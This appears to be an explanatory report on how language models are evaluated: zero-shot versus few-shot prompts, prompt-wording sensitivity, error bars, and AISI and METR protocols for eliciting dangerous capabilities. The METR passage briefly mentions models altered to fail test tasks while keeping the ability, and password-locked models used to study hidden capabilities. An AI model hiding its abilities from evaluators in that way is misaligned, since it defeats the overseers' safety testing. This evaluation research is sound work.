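| HumanEval | Write Python code | 0 | No |
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions | 0 | No |
| BigBenchHard | Solve difficult reasoning problems | 3 | Yes |
| DROP | Read a passage and work out an answer | 3 | No |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 4 | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 6 | No |
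| GSM8K | Solve grade-school maths problems | 8 | Yes |
| PopQA | Answer questions about obscure subjects | 15 | No |

Many of these choices followed precedent. PopQA's creators had recommended 15 examples, the three examples for DROP matched the set-up used for Llama 3, and the GSM8K examples came from the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting.

The Tülu 3 team chose its MMLU setting by experiment. An intermediate version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% with the traditional five examples and no written reasoning. The team then tried three zero-shot prompts. With two that asked for step-by-step reasoning in slightly different words, the model scored 57.8% and 67.4%. With the third, which asked it to summarise its reasoning concisely, it scored 68.8%, so the team adopted that prompt.

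The wording of the zero-shot prompt therefore decided whether zero-shot or few-shot came out ahead.

The team held back a second group of tests during development, partly to avoid tailoring the model to its tests. The held-back tests were all zero-shot because the team wanted prompts that resembled how people use models. It avoided presenting solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

Trials on older models suggested that leaving out solved examples would rarely lower scores much and could raise them. On one mathematics test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 21.2% with prompts that contained examples and were adapted from base-model testing, and 54.7% with a zero-shot prompt that asked for reasoning. The zero-shot prompt also explained the answer format and showed three sample answers without their questions, so leaving out solved examples was only one of several changes. A few weaker models scored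 lower with the zero-shot prompt.

### What companies do now

According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, everyone was testing instruction-tuned and reasoning models zero-shot by early 2025, and few-shot prompts for such models are now "very rare". The exception is a task the model wasn't trained for, which it has to learn from the examples. Examples also make some reasoning models perform worse, which gave companies another reason to drop the examples.

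Base models are still evaluated differently. Lambert describes comparing the probabilities of the possible answers as the standard way to score a base model. A company may therefore test a model few-shot before instruction tuning and zero-shot afterwards. The difference between the two scores then reflects both the extra training and the new prompt.

Other settings now matter more than the number of examples. In OpenAI's table, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.6% on the science test GPQA at low reasoning effort and 77.2% at high effort. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on a test of command-line work when given three to five times as long. Adding four examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's scores by only a point or two on most text-classification tests.

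Lambert considers comparisons between companies unreliable because companies write their own prompts for important benchmarks, often without publishing them, and use different software to run the models. They also don't disclose which public tests they used to guide development.

Scores also vary randomly between runs. When Lambert's team repeated tests on 14 models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a difference of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026 with nearly equal headline scores, which gave buyers little help in choosing between them.

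### What could a capable misuser obtain?

Safety evaluators often need to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Such a person might spend weeks on prompts and tools, so typical use is a poor guide to the danger.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes how the UK's AISI evaluates models with open-ended questions, whose answers usually run 100 to 400 words. AISI relies more on these than on multiple-choice questions because they resemble real conversations and don't let a model find the answer by ruling out wrong options.

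The questions should also suit the person who might ask them. A layperson's question might include a common misconception, while an expert's might combine several fields of research. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that question writers often make their questions too much like an exam.

AISI runs the elicitation once, with every technique it thinks likely to help, although in principle it would repeat the process for each kind of user, with only the tools and techniques that user could realistically use. The result estimates what highly skilled users could get from the model. It may also predict what everyone will be able to do later, since chat products may eventually include tools that only experts use today.

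Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise. If a model scores poorly even after this effort, unskilled users probably won't get much from it. But a high score doesn't show how many people could reproduce it, so it may overstate the danger from unskilled users.

AISI uses three separate sets of questions. It draws the few-shot examples from a training set, chooses among techniques on a validation set, and then runs the best ones on a test set. This keeps the choice of prompt from inflating the final score. AISI also generates several answers to each question, typically five, and averages their grades.

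The evaluator tunes the set-up separately for each model, because some respond particularly well to examples while others are sensitive to temperature, which controls how random their output is. It spends more time tuning when a model comes from an unfamiliar family or when early results suggest it could beat the previous best.

AISI also needs a model to grade the answers. AISI acts as a developer when it builds this grader, and it found that few-shot prompting and written reasoning significantly improved the grading. For each new system, human experts typically grade 50 answers on each test so that AISI can check whether the automatic grades still agree with theirs.

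AISI has since standardised this work across its teams. Under its protocol, researchers must establish a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into the prompt, fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They must also report the techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The protocol distinguishes misusers by their skill at prompting, their computing power and their knowledge of the subject. Some techniques need a lot of computing power, and misusers need to know the subject well enough to ask good questions and recognise a wrong answer. Someone might have the patience to write five good examples but not know enough chemistry to tell whether the reply is right.

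### Which failures count?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, decides which of a model's failures to disregard. Its guidance concerns models that work on their own on tasks such as fixing a server or writing software, so tools and fine-tuning matter more than solved examples.

METR (2024) recommends measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Somebody might steal the model and fine-tune it, or millions of users might try different prompts until one works. A developer might also have altered the model so that it fails the test's particular tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

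Evaluators first give the model basic training and good tools. They then work through its failures on a set of development tasks and sort them into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. They include refusals, software bugs and not following a simple format.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
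- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that might do harm on others. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for instance, but less checking could cause mistakes elsewhere.

On the final test, evaluators fix spurious failures or count them as successes. They count real failures as failures, though they should already have tried to overcome them on the development tasks. For failures that involve trade-offs, they can either forgive them or make a reasonable attempt to fix them beforehand and then count any that remain.

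Under these rules, many of the effects of examples would disappear from the score. In the earlier 200-question example, the software couldn't read 24 correct answers because of their format. METR's approach would count all 24 as correct, whether or not the prompt contained examples. The money-laundering test that left out the transaction's identifier would need to be fixed before anyone drew conclusions from it.

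Under METR's example protocol, elicitation is sufficient when another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" improve the results. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having a second team try to improve them. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, the kind *The Elicitation Game* used to compare elicitation techniques.

METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It acknowledges that the work is labour-intensive and that evaluators will overestimate the model if they forgive a real failure, or underestimate it if they miss an easy fix. When METR published the guidance in March 2024, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

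### Measuring elicitation in training compute

A gain of five points from examples on one test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points from a web browser on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They estimate how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the technique:

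```
C  = compute used to train the model
p  = the model's score without the technique
p* = the model's score with the technique
C' = compute needed to reach p* without the technique

compute-equivalent gain = C' / C
```

Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot and 68% with examples. If a similar model with five times the training compute scores 68% zero-shot, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. For few-shot prompting, they used results from the GPT-3 models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights.

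On the SuperGLUE language tests, the model with 6.7 billion weights did better with examples than the 175-billion-weight model, which is about 26 times larger, did without them. On two other tests, examples only lifted the smaller model above one with 13 billion weights, about twice its size.

They also estimated the costs of each technique:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original compute) | Cost of running the model (multiple of original) |
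|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, less on other tests | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |

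The unit shows how large elicitation effects can be. But a gain of 26 on SuperGLUE applies only to that set of tests, whereas extra training compute tends to help with almost everything, so the gain doesn't make a small model equivalent to a large one.

The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose examples add four points. If zero-shot scores rise by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the gain is about 1.6. If they rise by only two points, the gain is 100. A large gain can therefore mean that scaling barely helps on that test, perhaps because the zero-shot prompt leaves the task unclear to models of every size.

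Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think the overall picture is informative. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models. All their figures predate reasoning models, for which examples sometimes lower the score. In those cases, the compute-equivalent gain would be below 1.

They propose a "safety buffer", in which protections begin before a model's measured score reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. If that level were 80% on some test, for example, protections might start at 65%. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so many people could improve a model after its release in ways that its developer hadn't tested. METR's protocol similarly adjusts the measured score for improvements that further elicitation might bring.

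### The case for each choice

The right setting depends partly on whether it would be worse to overestimate the model or to underestimate it. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers could end up with a disappointing product if it overestimates the model, so it has good reason to prefer a zero-shot test. If a developer wants to release a model because it seems unable to help with a weapon, an underestimate could be disastrous. That risk justifies testing the model with examples, tools and weeks of work, even if hardly any user would go to such lengths.

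Even with that much work, evaluators can't prove that a model is unable to do something, because someone may later find a better technique. This is the main argument for a safety buffer.

Evaluators who want comparable results have reason to keep a setting that others have already used, even an old-fashioned one. With MMLU's five fixed examples, they could compare GPT-3 in 2020 with GPT-4 in 2023. But a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. AISI tunes separately for each model to try to give every model its best chance, and the comparison is then fair only if each gets similar effort. Outsiders can check whether two prompts are the same much more easily than whether two teams tried equally hard.

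Zero-shot tests aren't always cheaper to run than few-shot tests. Five MMLU examples make the prompt several times longer, but the model needs to produce only one letter. A zero-shot prompt that asks for reasoning is short, but the answer may take hundreds of tokens, and each usually costs more than a prompt token. Zero-shot tests save more on labour, because nobody has to find, check and tune examples.

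Testing models on long tasks with tools costs much more than this. Lambert estimates that a thorough run of a modern suite of such tests costs more than $100,000. An evaluator with that budget can afford a few runs with examples, while a small research group may have to settle for a single zero-shot run of an ordinary benchmark.

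## How can one evaluation cover both kinds of use?

An evaluator can cover both users and developers by running the same questions zero-shot and few-shot, then reporting both scores and the gap between them with its margin of error. This works only if the two prompts are identical apart from the examples, and if each reflects the effort that somebody would really put into a prompt.

### A procedure

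Suppose an evaluator has 700 questions with known answers and wants the results to be useful both to people who type questions into a chat product and to developers who build software on the model.

1. Describe each user and fix their effort. The chat user types a request and tests nothing. The developer gets an afternoon and 200 of the questions to try prompts on.
2. Keep the other 500 questions for the final test, because a score on the questions used to choose a prompt tends to be too high.
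3. Write a zero-shot prompt with a clear instruction, the permitted answers and room for reasoning. Make the few-shot prompt by adding solved examples from the 200 questions and changing nothing else.
4. Run both prompts on the 500 questions with the same settings and the same generous limit on answer length. Unequal limits made the gap in the LogicDiff experiment hard to interpret.
5. Grade each answer for meaning and, separately, for format. A person who reads "Neptune" instead of "B" has the right answer, but a developer's program may fail on it.
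6. Report both scores, the gap, its margin of error, the number of examples and every prompt tried.

The few-shot score from this procedure shows the effect of the examples, which isn't quite the same as what a developer would get, because most developers' prompts contain no examples. The developer's score should therefore come from whichever prompt did best on the 200 questions, even if that is a zero-shot prompt with a better instruction.

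The money-laundering test by Nitarach and colleagues followed much of this design and ran each prompt five times. The detection scores hardly varied between runs. But repeating a prompt can't reveal a flaw in it, such as the missing transaction identifier, so someone should read a few of the finished prompts before the test starts.

### Is the gap bigger than chance?

Suppose the model scores 70% zero-shot and 75% few-shot on the 500 questions. These are the numbers of questions behind the two scores:

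| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right zero-shot | 320 | 30 |
| Wrong zero-shot | 55 | 95 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The gap between two scores then has a standard error, just as a single score does. The paper mostly compares two models, but the method works just as well for comparing two prompts.

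Each question gets +1 if the model was right only with examples, −1 if it was right only without them, and 0 otherwise:

```
average difference = (55 − 30) / 500             = 0.05, or 5 points
variance           = (55 + 30) / 500 − 0.05²     = 0.1675
standard error     = √(0.1675 / 500)             = 0.018, or 1.8 points
95% interval       = 5 ± 1.96 × 1.8              = about 1.4 to 8.6 points
```

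The interval excludes zero, so the examples probably did help. A tester who treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would reach a different conclusion:

```
standard error     = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 2.8 points
95% interval       = 5 ± 1.96 × 2.8                           = about −0.5 to 10.5 points
```

The paired calculation is more precise because some questions are hard with either prompt. If the sample happens to contain many of them, both scores fall and the gap between them barely changes. Readers can't do the paired calculation from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every question.

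Several questions about the same passage aren't fully independent evidence. When Miller accounted for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models tripled.

A test needs many questions to detect a small difference in scores. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, it takes about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. If examples change as many answers as they did here, the same formula gives about 1,500 questions for a three-point difference and over 13,000 for a one-point difference.

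Running each question several times also helps when the model's answers vary. In one of Miller's calculations for a test with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate noisier.

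The interval from 1.4 to 8.6 applies to one instruction and one set of examples, so it doesn't account for the choice of prompt. Another set of examples might give a gap outside that interval.

### Testing many wordings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed how much a trivial change to the prompt could matter. They changed only the format, such as whether the word "Passage" was in capitals and what punctuation followed it. They tested 53 tasks, using prompts with one or five examples.

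With ten random formats per task, the best format typically scored 7.5 points higher than the worst. The largest gap was 76 points, with the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. Using five examples instead of one did not eliminate these gaps. Chance could explain part of the typical gap, since the best and worst of ten equally good formats could differ by up to about 4.5 points on 1,000 questions.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 5,000 differently worded instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. When they changed "excludes" to "lacks" in prompts asking for a word without a certain letter, one version of Google's Flan-T5 lost 28 points on average and a larger version gained 46. The wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks they examined most closely.

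Testing every question with every wording is expensive. With 100 prompt templates and the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a model would have to give 1.4 million answers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that needs about 2% of them, the cost of two ordinary runs. The tester spreads the available runs evenly over the templates and questions, then fits a simple formula to the results:

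```
p(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − d)))

t = how well the template works
d = how difficult the question is
```

A template with *t* = 1 gives a 73% chance of success on a question with *d* = 0, and 27% on a harder one with *d* = 2. PromptEval uses such predictions to fill in the missing results and then scores every template. The formula assumes that a good template helps with every question, so it can estimate a template's overall score but can't show that one wording suits some questions and another suits others.

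Polo and colleagues suggest reading the resulting range of scores as a range of users. The median represents typical performance, the 95th percentile what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5th percentile what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. This would put both kinds of use on one scale, but the labels are only an interpretation, because the researchers generated the MMLU templates by varying the format rather than having experts and novices write them. Novices also leave out important facts, as in the medical study, and varying the format doesn't reproduce that. The extreme percentiles are the hardest to estimate from a small number of runs.

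On MMLU as a whole, the scores of the 15 open models in the study varied fairly little between templates, and Llama 3 70B ranked first with every template. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Some of that difference is probably luck, since the average subject has only about 250 questions.

### How much of the variation comes from grading?

These early studies mostly used strict scoring. Sclar and colleagues usually checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. Rewording the prompt can lower such a score even if the model still gives the right answer in different words.

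In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that strict scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared strict scoring with a second model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC, a school science test, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under strict scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The ranking of four open models also varied less between templates, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

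On the multiple-choice tests, the form of the answer changed along with the grading. Strict scoring used the probabilities of the options, while the judge read an answer the model had written. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model write, which also made a large difference in ChatBench. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

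Results on individual questions can also change while the average stays steady. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the figure was 52%.

Newer research finds that wording still matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%, and that the strongest models are sensitive to them much as smaller open models are. It seems right to fix the grading first, since that takes little work and removes a lot of false variation, and then to test several wordings.

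### Models with the same average can differ in consistency

Two models with the same average over many wordings can be very different to use. Suppose model A gets 70% of questions right however they are worded and the rest always wrong. Model B gets every question right with 70% of wordings. If each question comes in five independent wordings, these are their scores:

| | Average (%) | At least one of five right (%) | All five right (%) |
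|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 99.8 | 16.8 |

Model B's chance of answering a question correctly at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, and its chance of answering correctly all five times is 0.7⁵. A user who can recognise a right answer and is willing to rephrase would prefer model B. A user who has to rely on the first reply to every question would do equally well with either model, but with model A they could learn which questions to avoid.

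In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this with more than 20 models on six benchmarks. They reworded the questions themselves, for example from "What is the capital of France?" to "Which city is France's capital?". In 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores, the model that did better on "at least one of five" did worse on "all five".

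That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because with two wordings the two measures always add up to twice the average. If two models have equal averages, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of the pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points better on "all five" and 9.3 points worse on "at least one".

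Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't measure consistency across different wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the question was worded the same way and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed.

Even the strongest models answer less consistently than you would expect from their average scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

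The 86% shows how much a score that looks nearly perfect can drop when a model must be right every time. It doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

### Average, minimum or maximum?

Averaging scores over different prompt wordings suits questions about typical chat use, where the evaluator can't control what people type. Mizrahi and colleagues also recommend it to companies presenting a new model, because it reduces the influence of an unusually good or bad prompt.

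A developer who will choose one prompt and keep it needs the maximum, meaning the score of the best single prompt, checked on new questions. On a rhyming task, one version of the open model Falcon scored 74% with its best instruction and only 17% on average. A developer who found that instruction could have had a usable product, while most people typing their own would have thought the model hopeless. (Luck may have raised the 74% somewhat, because it is the best of a couple of hundred instructions, each tested on 100 questions.)

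The "at least one of five" score would mislead that developer because it allows a different wording for every question. In the example above, model B reaches 99.8% by this measure, but a developer who had to fix one wording in advance would still get about 70%.

The strictest measure, which counts only questions that the model gets right with every wording the tester tries, suits software that runs without supervision and people who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The score depends on how many wordings the tester uses. Model B scores 16.8% with five wordings and 2.8% with ten, so any report of the score has to include the number of wordings.

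For chatbots, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combination of the maximum and the average:

```
combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))
```

For Falcon's rhymes, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. The formula penalises a model that depends on a particular wording, but nobody using Falcon would have a 32% success rate. The maximum and the average are easier to interpret separately.

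### Weighting the scores by use

An evaluator who needs a single number for developers could weight the two scores by how often developers use each kind of prompt. About a fifth of the software templates that Mao and colleagues studied contained examples. With the scores from the 500-question test, that gives:

```
weighted score = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 = 71
```

The weight is uncertain because it comes from public code and counts templates, not how often people use them. With a gap of only five points, this hardly matters, since the score stays between 70.3 and 72.5 whether 5% or 50% of prompts have examples. A large gap makes the weight much more important. LLaDA scored 22% zero-shot and 70% with eight examples on school mathematics, so its weighted score would be about 32% if a fifth of prompts had examples and 46% if half did.

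The calculation also assumes that developers who use examples have the same tasks as everyone else. They probably add examples where they help most, for instance to explain a company's own categories. Their gain could then be much larger than five points, and 71% would be too low.

Weighting works better when the evaluator knows the whole population. In the money-laundering test, a third of the selected transactions were criminal, compared with 0.12% of the full data. Nitarach and colleagues weighted each selected transaction by one divided by its chance of being selected, so that the kinds less likely to be selected counted for more. A program that flags everything scores 50% on F1 without the weights and 0.25% with them. The language models also scored about 0.25% with the weights, and these weighted scores give a much better idea of how the models would do at a bank.

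Nitarach and colleagues could calculate those weights because they drew the sample from a complete list of transactions. There is no public list of the prompts developers send to models, so an evaluator should publish the zero-shot and few-shot scores separately. A company whose records show examples in 60% of its prompts can then calculate that its weighted score is 73%.
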